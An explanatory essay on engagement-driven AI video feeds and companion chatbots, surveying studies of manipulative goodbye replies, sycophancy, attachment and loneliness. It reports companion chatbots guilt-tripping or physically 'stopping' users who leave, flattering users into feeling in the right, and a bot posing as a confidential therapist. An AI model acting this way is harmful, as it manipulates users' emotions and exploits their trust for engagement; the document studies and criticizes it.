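The model may return in another form. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was negotiating with a startup that wanted to turn the technology into a tool for filmmakers. The startup's founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former head, Bill Peebles. The two sides had not agreed on terms. 杨 (2026) summarizes the report in Chinese in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*.

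### Vibes, Pocket and generated advertising

Meta launched Vibes, its own feed of AI videos, a few days before Sora came out. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) describes it as a place in the Meta AI app to create, remix and share short clips. Like Sora, Vibes recommended clips based on what a person had already engaged with (Fortune, 2025). Meta later tested Vibes as a separate app, and ContentGrip's *Meta spins off Vibes as a standalone app for AI-generated videos* says users can also post their clips to Instagram and Facebook.

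In mid-December 2025, the Meta AI app had 4.2 million daily and 26.6 million monthly users, according to Sensor Tower estimates cited by Moore and Moore. These totals are a poor guide to the appeal of Vibes, because they include people who open the app only to use the chatbot.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted on the company's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that users would soon find an AI that understands them and can "even generate great personalized content". Pocket, an app that Meta launched in July 2026, still generates content on request. Users create interactive "gizmos" from text prompts, according to *Meta launches Pocket creative app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

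Meanwhile, Meta continues to improve how it ranks existing videos. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* reports that Meta's largest update yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Because Instagram has billions of users, that is a lot of extra sessions.

Advertising comes closest to the full loop, because Kuaishou's system bases new ads on viewers' histories. But it shows the same finished ads to similar people instead of refining a series of ads based on one person's reactions. Kuaishou also owns Kling AI, a video generator that averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March 2026, compared with Sora's 4.7 million, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). The company therefore has the generator, the feed and the viewing histories that the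 full loop would need.

| System | Who decides what to make | What the company is known to optimize | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | The user, with a prompt | Ranking for creation and remixing | Closed in April 2026 |
| Vibes | The user, with a prompt or remix | Ranking based on past engagement | Separate app in testing |
| Pocket | The user, with a prompt | Not disclosed | Launched in July 2026 |
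| Kuaishou's generated ads | A model, from the viewer's history | Response to ads and ad revenue | Tested on live users in 2026 |

### What a clip costs

The research firm Sacra estimates in *Why Sora failed* that a ten-second Sora clip cost about $1.30 and took about 40 minutes of graphics processor (GPU) time. At that rate, an hour of clips made for one viewer would cost about $468 and take 240 GPU-hours, so 240 GPUs would have to run continuously to generate clips as fast as one person watches them.

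These numbers may be too high. Sacra puts the total cost of Sora's video generation at $15 million a day, while the Wall Street Journal reported about $1 million for the app. At $1.30 each, the seven million daily clips the team mentioned would have cost about $9 million. If the Journal's figure applied to the same number of clips, each would have cost 14 cents, and an hour of them about $51. The real cost per clip was probably higher, because use had fallen by the time the Journal reported. Either way, generating a feed for one person cost far more than showing existing videos.

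Generating four candidates and showing the best one, as Chai does with text, would quadruple the cost of each clip shown. Viewers would also have to wait for the system to respond to their reactions. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says that each Sora clip took minutes to make, so a viewer who swiped one away would have seen many others before a replacement based on that reaction was ready. Faster generators reduce both problems. A hundredfold improvement would cut the cost of an hour of video, at Sacra's price, to $4.68, and a company could lower it further by generating only some of the clips in a feed.

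### How little one viewer reveals

An electrode in a monkey's brain records the response to an image within a fraction of a second, and the experimenter can show the same image again. A person scrolling a feed provides much poorer information. They may swipe away a clip because it bored them, because their bus arrived, or because they had just seen something similar.

Suppose the system measures only whether the viewer finishes each clip. The viewer finishes 50% of ordinary clips and would finish 55% of clips with a warmer narrator. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a tester would need to show the viewer about 1,560 clips of each kind. With ten-second clips, testing this one feature would take up to nearly nine hours of viewing. If each clip were new, the test would cost about $4,000 at Sacra's price.

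A large effect takes far fewer clips to detect. If the warmer narrator raised the share to 70%, about 90 clips of each kind would be enough, which would take half an hour to watch and cost about $230. A system that gradually shifts towards whatever seems to work doesn't have to wait for statistical certainty, although it will sometimes respond to noise. It could therefore find a viewer's strongest preferences fairly soon, but would need much longer to find the fine adjustments that might make a clip more appealing than anything in the catalogue.

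Data from other viewers can speed this up, as they do at Netflix, though less for people with unusual tastes.

### Media that other people also see

People often watch a video partly because others are watching it. They send it to friends, quote it and read the comments. A clip made for one viewer has no other audience at first, however well it matches that viewer's tastes.

The Sora team learned by accident how appealing it was to see other people in generated videos. The cameo feature let users put themselves and consenting friends into generated scenes. Dimson hadn't expected it to work, but within days the team's own feed consisted entirely of cameos. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, told Sequoia Capital that a week later "this is still all we do". He said they probably wouldn't have launched a feed of AI content that lacked a human feel. A clip that Peebles made of someone else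 as a packaged action figure drew thousands of remixes.

Making a cameo personal doesn't require measuring the viewer's responses. A clip of Dimson in an anime fight is funny to colleagues and probably not to strangers. Its appeal comes partly from knowing that the friend is real and will see it too, which a private clip can't reproduce, however realistic it looks. A company could let viewers share clips made for them, but their friends would be watching something fitted to someone else.

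Cameos didn't save Sora, so even this appeal has limits. Sharing also matters less for some media. People mostly watch pornography alone, so a pornographic clip loses little if nobody else will ever see it, and the viewer may prefer that. Pornography was already one of Barrett's examples of a superstimulus.

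## How companion chatbots keep people talking

People mostly talk to companion chatbots alone. These chatbots use ordinary features of friendship, such as shared memories, signs of affection and reluctance to say goodbye. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI openly offer companionship, but *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designers intended, so ChatGPT can be one too.

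### How many people use them

In November 2026, Gallup published a survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look things up. Gault puts the sample at more than 16,000, while Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives 15,925.

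In the United States, 27% of adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social ties to AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers interacted with AI companions at least a few times a month. The surveys used different questions and covered different age groups, so these percentages don't show a trend.

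Wide use doesn't imply a strong attraction. In most countries Gallup surveyed, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% in Poland. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. One would expect different answers if companions generally outdid friends, although Gallup's researchers warn that people may expect different things of a chatbot. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but the survey doesn't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

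### The parts of a companion

*She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 30 heavy users. People liked the emotional resonance and personally suited replies that a good friend can offer, along with the constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance that no friend can. Branding mattered less than one might expect, since some people used Replika as a writing assistant and others confided in ChatGPT.

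The paper's title is almost a definition of a superstimulus. But Manoli and colleagues deliberately recruited heavy chatbot users and did not offer them an equally available person as an alternative.

A companion app typically combines several features, and each one draws on a response that people have to one another:

| Feature | Social response it draws on | How a human relationship differs |
|---|---|---|
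| Persona chosen by the user | Attraction to a particular kind of person | Friends have characters of their own, which nobody else can edit |
| Constant availability | Comfort in having someone to turn to | A friend gives up time or sleep to be there |
| Memory | Pleasure in being known | Both people remember, and no company can delete what they share |
| Simulated feeling | Empathy and the urge to protect | Distress is usually a sign that someone needs help |
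| Unprompted messages | The sense that someone is thinking of you | A friend has to think of you before writing |
| Resistance to goodbyes | Politeness and curiosity | A friend has other things to do as well |
| Paid intimacy | Desire for affection and sex | A partner can refuse, and wants things too |

Users can personalize a chatbot themselves by choosing its persona, which requires no reward model. Replika's users pick a name, an avatar and a type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner. Some Character.AI users base a character on someone they already admire. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who made a chatbot of a celebrity crush. It copied his way of speaking almost perfectly, and the option of adding his voice made the situation "especially difficult".

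Memory can make a companion chatbot hard to leave. Shen and colleagues report that in 2025, Character.AI warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". Someone who leaves a friend still has the old letters, but a user who deletes an account loses the record of the relationship along with the companion.

Simulated feeling can lead users to worry about the chatbot. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realized, with some alarm, that the companion existed only as long as they kept talking, and who wanted to know how it would manage if they no longer could. Other Replika users have reported guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting it, and some companions have said they were hurt by this or afraid of it. Guilt about neglecting a friend usually leads people to look after the friend,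 but a chatbot gains nothing from the attention, so the guilt doesn't serve its usual purpose.

Many of these users know they are talking to a machine. Manoli and colleagues found that people formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities, a tension they call bounded personhood. One Reddit user in Shen's data said the hardest part was knowing that the chatbot wasn't real but being too used to it to stop. Barrett's remedy for superstimuli relied on people recognizing them, but recognition isn't enough for at least some of these users.

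Less is known about unprompted messages and paid intimacy. Earlier research cited by Shen and colleagues lists notifications among the features that might encourage addictive use, along with empathetic, agreeable and unpredictable replies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz all sold premium add-ons. A company can also withdraw a companion's affection from all users at once. The same paper notes that users reported grief-like reactions when Replika removed erotic role-play.

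### What happens when a user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. The share of conversations that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2% across three datasets, and was higher for longer conversations.

The researchers then audited six of the most downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The abstract describes the goodbyes as "real farewells", but no human users took part in the audit.

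The share of replies to goodbyes that were manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The often-quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, offered the user something to stay for, or ignored the goodbye. Some described physically stopping the user from leaving.

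These replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. But the audit used popular characters on several apps, and some of those characters may have been written to be possessive.

To test whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot responded with either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative reply, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

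| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
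| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one did. People sent up to 14 times as many messages, according to the paper's summary, though the averages for the "one more thing" reply work out to nearly 16 times. Part of that increase is to be expected, because anyone who wants to hear the one more thing has to answer.

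The extra messages from people who stayed were statistically linked to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of people said again that they were leaving, 43% replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. At least in this case, a chatbot could increase something like wanting without increasing liking. The reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

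The more forceful replies provoked a backlash. After the first experiment, participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot had been "clingy" and "possessive", and some compared it to former partners. People who read that the chatbot had grabbed the user's arm were much more likely to say that they would stop using the app, that they would warn others about it, and that the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" reply kept people talking longest and did not significantly increase any of these reactions, though people recognized it as manipulative. It may look better than it should, because the neutral reply in this experiment was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now."

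A company that tested these replies on live users would therefore have good reason to drop the arm-grabbing and keep the teasing, and it could do so without anyone deciding to manipulate people.

The effect on total use is probably small, however. The teasing reply added 82 seconds, so if 12% of conversations included a goodbye and every goodbye got this reply, the average conversation would be about ten seconds longer. By comparison, Chai's reward model, which influenced every reply, lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The effect could be larger if people who stay for one more message often end up staying for an hour, but the experiment's ten-minute limit kept it from detecting this. The experiment also didn't measure how long people would stay if a friend had one more thing to tell them.

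### Which features come from training on engagement

Chai, Meta and MiniMax (the company behind Talkie) have demonstrably optimized the replies themselves for engagement. Knox and colleagues write that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot with millions of users, also explicitly optimized it for engagement.

The evidence is less direct for simulated feeling. The share of replies with a positive tone rose as Meta developed its characters, so engagement testing may favor displays of warmth. But Meta changed other things at the same time, and a reply can be cheerful without professing love. For personas, memory, notifications and paid extras, the argument rests mainly on companies' motives. Apps that earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases benefit when people stay, and they could easily test these features on live users. But the experiments that Chai and Meta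 published varied the replies, not these features.

Manipulative replies to users' goodbyes also belong among the suspected cases, although their effect on users is well established. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these replies come from optimization, developers' instructions or some accidental effect of training. The differences between apps don't settle the question. Chai's chatbots gave such replies least often of the five commercial apps (13.5%), even though the company's original training label penalized any reply after which the user left. Talkie's were among the worst (57%). Both companies have trained on signs of engagement, so something else must explain much of the difference between them.

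Fiction is one possible source of chatbots' pleas for users to stay. Characters in romances have long said "don't go" and caught someone's arm, and language models are trained on many romances. Role-play apps also invite users to write such characters. A model could learn this behavior in pre-training and produce it when a real user says goodbye, without anyone having rewarded it.

Knox and colleagues allow for several causes at once. They discuss four potentially harmful traits in detail and 14 more briefly. One is the lack of a natural endpoint, since a companion never moves away, grows apart from the user or dies. Another is high attachment anxiety, which in a person means fear of being abandoned. The other two are companions' tendency to make people feel protective of them and the risk that the company will discontinue them.

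The paper considers which of eight causes might contribute to each trait. These include training data that contains the trait, optimizing for the wrong objective, commercial incentives and short design cycles. A companion is also digital, so it can persist indefinitely, and society has no established norms for relationships with one. Developers may try to make its emotions believable, and they may serve what users want now over what they want on reflection, like handing a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit.

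Knox and colleagues present these causal links as hypotheses, and they drew some of the traits from science fiction. Their list is still useful because each cause suggests a different remedy. For example, if a company stopped rewarding engagement, its chatbots might still generate messages begging users to stay, because characters in their training data did the same.

Some remedies are simple. Knox and colleagues point out that children were distressed when their Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died of neglect. In some later versions, a well-kept pet found a partner and left home, which gave the child a happy ending and a reason to stop playing. Flourish also shows that a companion can let people leave, but it is only one app, and it differs from the others in its purpose and funding as well as its replies.

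### When people can't stop

Shen and colleagues studied how people who feel addicted to chatbots describe the experience. They searched Reddit for posts about AI and addiction, and used a language model to pick the most relevant ones from each forum. The lead researcher screened these, leaving 794 posts and comments. Three researchers then read the material and grouped it into themes. They narrowed the analysis to people reporting their own addiction, which left 334 entries from 14 forums.

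Three types emerged from the reading:

- **Escapist roleplay (125 cases).** Users become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters, often preferring them to their own lives.
- **Pseudosocial companion (86 cases).** Users form a strong emotional attachment to a chatbot, which they treat as a friend, relative or partner.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole (13 cases).** As the name suggests, the attraction is following one question after another.

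These add up to only 224 because many entries had too little detail to assign a type. When roleplay and companionship overlapped, the researchers chose whichever seemed to be the main one.

Of the 197 entries that described symptoms, 55% mentioned constant preoccupation, 32% mentioned conflict with work, school or other activities, and 23% mentioned failed attempts to cut down. Two people had dreams about relapsing. Preoccupation was more common among role-players, while people attached to a companion more often had trouble managing their emotions.

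Shen and colleagues trace all three types to what they call the AI Genie phenomenon, in which people get exactly what they want with minimal effort. A user can request any number of characters and stories and adjust each one by typing. Much of this personalization doesn't depend on training on approval, because a user can describe their perfect fantasy world in a prompt and any capable model that follows instructions will supply it. Training on approval does encourage agreeable replies, but these came up in only 13 of the 86 companion cases. That count could be too low, since people may notice flattery less readily than a feature they control.

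The data can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction. The posts are also self-reports, and some critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition, because few studies show that it seriously impairs people's lives. Still, some accounts are hard to dismiss as ordinary enthusiasm. One person reported repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app, and said that doing anything other than using it had begun to cause chest pain.

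### Character.AI

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create characters with distinct personalities and can publish them for others to talk to. By 2024, according to De Freitas and colleagues, the company faced a legal dispute involving a mother who blamed one of its chatbots for her son's suicide. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) describes private lawsuits alleging that the chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, and investigations by American states and foreign regulators. These are allegations, and a young person's distress can have many causes.

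In 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company called its steps "more conservative than our peers". In 2026 it announced further measures, including closer monitoring of conversations and help for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the court notice *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that the company estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, and said it would wind the platform down if no buyer wanted to keep it running. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high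 development costs. Such costs can exceed revenue even when a product holds people's attention.

Character.ai said on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won its app, brand and AI models at auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Dent (2026) calls the winner a mystery company in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, though Giella had reported that its backer was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Disney is to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with some of its legal claims.

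The sale would include users' chat histories, which Character.AI says the buyer needs so that people can keep talking to their characters. These histories also record what millions of people respond to, which is the information needed to tailor a companion to each of them. State officials count more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million held by minors. Excluding the minors' accounts, the winning bid comes to less than $2 per American account, although many of these accounts are probably dormant.

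Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data, arguing that the proposed terms wouldn't require a buyer to delete people's data on request. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups and promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". Character.AI now says that the buyer won't receive under-18s' accounts and will uphold its privacy standards. The court hasn't yet approved either sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

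## What repeated use does to liking, wanting and wellbeing

People who post about chatbot addiction chose their companion and chose to write about it, so their accounts can't show how the same companion would affect someone else. Trials that assign people to a chatbot at random avoid this selection problem. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports the most detailed one, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues. They tested whether liking fell as wanting rose, with people enjoying the chatbot less over the weeks while missing it more.

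### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary one trait of a chatbot by known amounts, as a pharmacologist varies a dose. They chose "relationship-seeking", which covers joking, simulating emotion, claiming life experience, confiding in the user and taking a personal interest. Their chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. To change its manner they used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity at one layer of the network:

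new activity = old activity + λ · v

Here v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. The researchers trained v on pairs of replies, one warm and one reserved, so that adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the reserved one more likely. The chatbot was warmest at λ = 1, formal and distant at λ = −1, and the ordinary Llama at λ = 0.

Prompting would have been simpler than steering, but users can talk a chatbot out of following an instruction. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, prompted chatbots shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

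The vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. The results therefore can't separate the effect of a warm manner from the effect of flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the population, signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. They also randomized whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot had notes on earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

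### Liking fades while sadness at parting grows

Most of the published comparisons set the two warm versions against the two cold ones:

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold, on average | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for warm |
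| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for warm |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after the month |

The gap between ratings of the warm and cold chatbots shrank partly because people got used to the warmth, but slightly more because they came to like the cold versions. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Between the first session and the twentieth, this comes to a fall of about 3 points and a rise of nearly 4. If both trends continued in a straight line, the gap would close after about 12 more sessions, but the trial ended before this could be tested.

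Companies usually collect the preferences they train on within a single conversation. The warm chatbot's advantage at that stage was nearly three times as large as it was after a month, so a reward model trained on first impressions would overvalue warmth.

Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement that they were sad the week's conversations were over. These ratings rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer versions of the chatbot. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Over the same month, they felt less and less understood by it. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also wears off in long human relationships, but healthy attachment brings benefits as it deepens.

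Sadness at parting is related to wanting but distinct from it. Participants earned £12 an hour and talked on a fixed schedule, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have sought out more conversation in their own time. A final task came closest to testing this. The researchers announced that the servers would shut down and let people leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% stayed, and they were also much sadder on the weekly measure than those who left.

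Overall, though, the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because a surprising number of people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those people, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Warmth clearly raised the attachment that people reported, but its effect on the one behavior that required them to give anything up is much less clear.

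The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 28% to 44%. The two trials drew on the same pool of people, but participants were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so this comparison is not randomized. People who were sadder to stop were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, but this is only a correlation, and a general fondness for chatbots could explain both.

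### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also fitted trends to each participant's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23% came to like it less but grew sadder to leave, which the researchers interpret as a sign of dependency forming.

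For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this last pattern. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that implies a rate of about 25% with the warm versions and 21% with the cold ones, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The difference was larger for the combination closest to a real companion, a warm chatbot and personal conversation. Compared with a cold chatbot and conversation about politics, it produced one extra case per 11 people, or about 27% against 18%.

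"Dependency" is a strong word for what the researchers measured. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose sadness rose from 20 to 24 counts the same as one whose sadness rose from 20 to 80. The researchers did not diagnose anyone, and the classification does not account for whether people were neglecting sleep, work or friends. The evidence for the one-in-23 figure also barely passes the usual test of statistical significance. The figure is a reasonable early warning, but not an estimate of how many users become addicted.

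### The strongest dose was not the most attractive

The chatbot was most engaging at λ = 0.5. Attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and interest in future AI companionship also peaked there. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. People may find a machine that claims to have had a childhood unsettling in a similar way.

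The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model behaved like the steered Llama at about λ = 0.28, warmer than neutral but below the most attractive strength. Scores had been rising by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale. A company that tests new versions on users has good reason to stop near the strength they find most appealing, so people's aversion to extreme warmth gives them little protection against a chatbot tuned this way.

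An average curve also can't show whether everyone has the same peak, and each person in the trial got only one strength. If some people loved λ = 1 and others couldn't stand it, the average would dip there, but a company could still gain by fitting the strength to each user. Tastes did differ at the outset. Based on survey answers, the researchers classed 56% of participants as enthusiasts for humanlike AI and 44% as sceptics.

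Memory was the trial's only direct test of personalization, and it barely increased the chatbot's appeal. People noticed it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose chatbot had notes gave an average of 84 out of 100, while the others gave 33. But people with the note-keeping chatbot found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful, and memory moved ratings only 3 points along the scale from tool to friend. Even without notes, warm versions seemed 13 points more personalized than cold ones, so a friendly manner can create part of the impression of being known.

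This is substantial evidence against the idea that knowing more about someone makes a chatbot much harder to resist. It is weaker evidence against the idea that personalized training would do so, because the notes gave the chatbot facts about the person, but nothing in the trial pushed it towards the kinds of reply that person had rated highly.

### Flattering advice

Kirk's trial varied warmth and flattery together. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated flattery in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often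 as leading commercial ones did.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply humanlike or machinelike (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI (801 people) | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare average ratings after flattering replies with those after critical ones. Of the participants who also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. People nevertheless rated the quality of flattering replies 9% to 15% higher, and their ratings of how likely they were to come back with similar questions were about 13% higher. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

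These are large effects for a single exchange, but the experiments had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them surer of themselves. The effects were also smallest when the conflict was real, which is the case that matters most. The answers about returning are intentions stated right after the exchange.

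In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled chatbots and choose one to continue with. One was flattering, one was challenging, and one was neutral, giving several points of view without taking sides. People chose the flattering chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one more often said its advice was the most objective.

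In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, extra flattery slightly lowered enjoyment. Participants discussed assigned tasks, such as investments, that didn't call for sympathy. People may value flattery more when they have just described a quarrel with someone they love.

### Why studies of loneliness disagree

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) reports that companions help, and PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a similar result. In contrast, an August 2026 headline from Stanford HAI reads *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how long the studies lasted, what they compared companions with, and whether people chose how much to use them.

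Right after a conversation, people in Kirk's main trial were in a slightly better mood if their chatbot was warm (by 2.5 points out of 100), which would have looked like a benefit in a short study. The advantage shrank over the weeks. At the end of the month, the estimated effect of warmth on emotional health, a score based mainly on wellbeing, depression and anxiety, was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, the estimate was 0.04, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10. These margins are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average benefit or harm from warmth over four weeks.

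What people talked about mattered slightly more. Those who discussed their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. Compared with having only one session, discussing feelings made no difference, while discussing politics helped somewhat. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who discussed their feelings missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed. This evidence is weak because it again relies on a non-randomized comparison between two trials. The published estimate for politics (0.09) is also almost at the bottom of its margin of error (0.08 to 0.25), which looks like a misprint.

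Everyone in Kirk's trials talked to a chatbot at least once, so if a cold chatbot relieved loneliness as much as a warm one, comparing the two would not reveal the relief. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) has the same limitation. It reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

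*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 306 people to give up AI for two weeks and 319 to give it up for one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group. But those people gave up AI for work as well as for company, and they knew they had given it up, so some may have felt better because they expected to.

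Self-selection causes the most confusion. In Fang's trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial doesn't settle this, because it randomized the version of the chatbot but not the amount of use.

The study behind the Stanford headline has the same limitation. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; final version in Nature Human Behaviour, 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Those who did reported lower wellbeing than equally intensive users who didn't, especially if they also confided in the chatbots a lot. Yet more intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found.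 The two studies measured use differently. Zhang's intensity scale also counts emotional connection and the number of chatbots someone uses, so it may reflect enthusiasm as well as hours.

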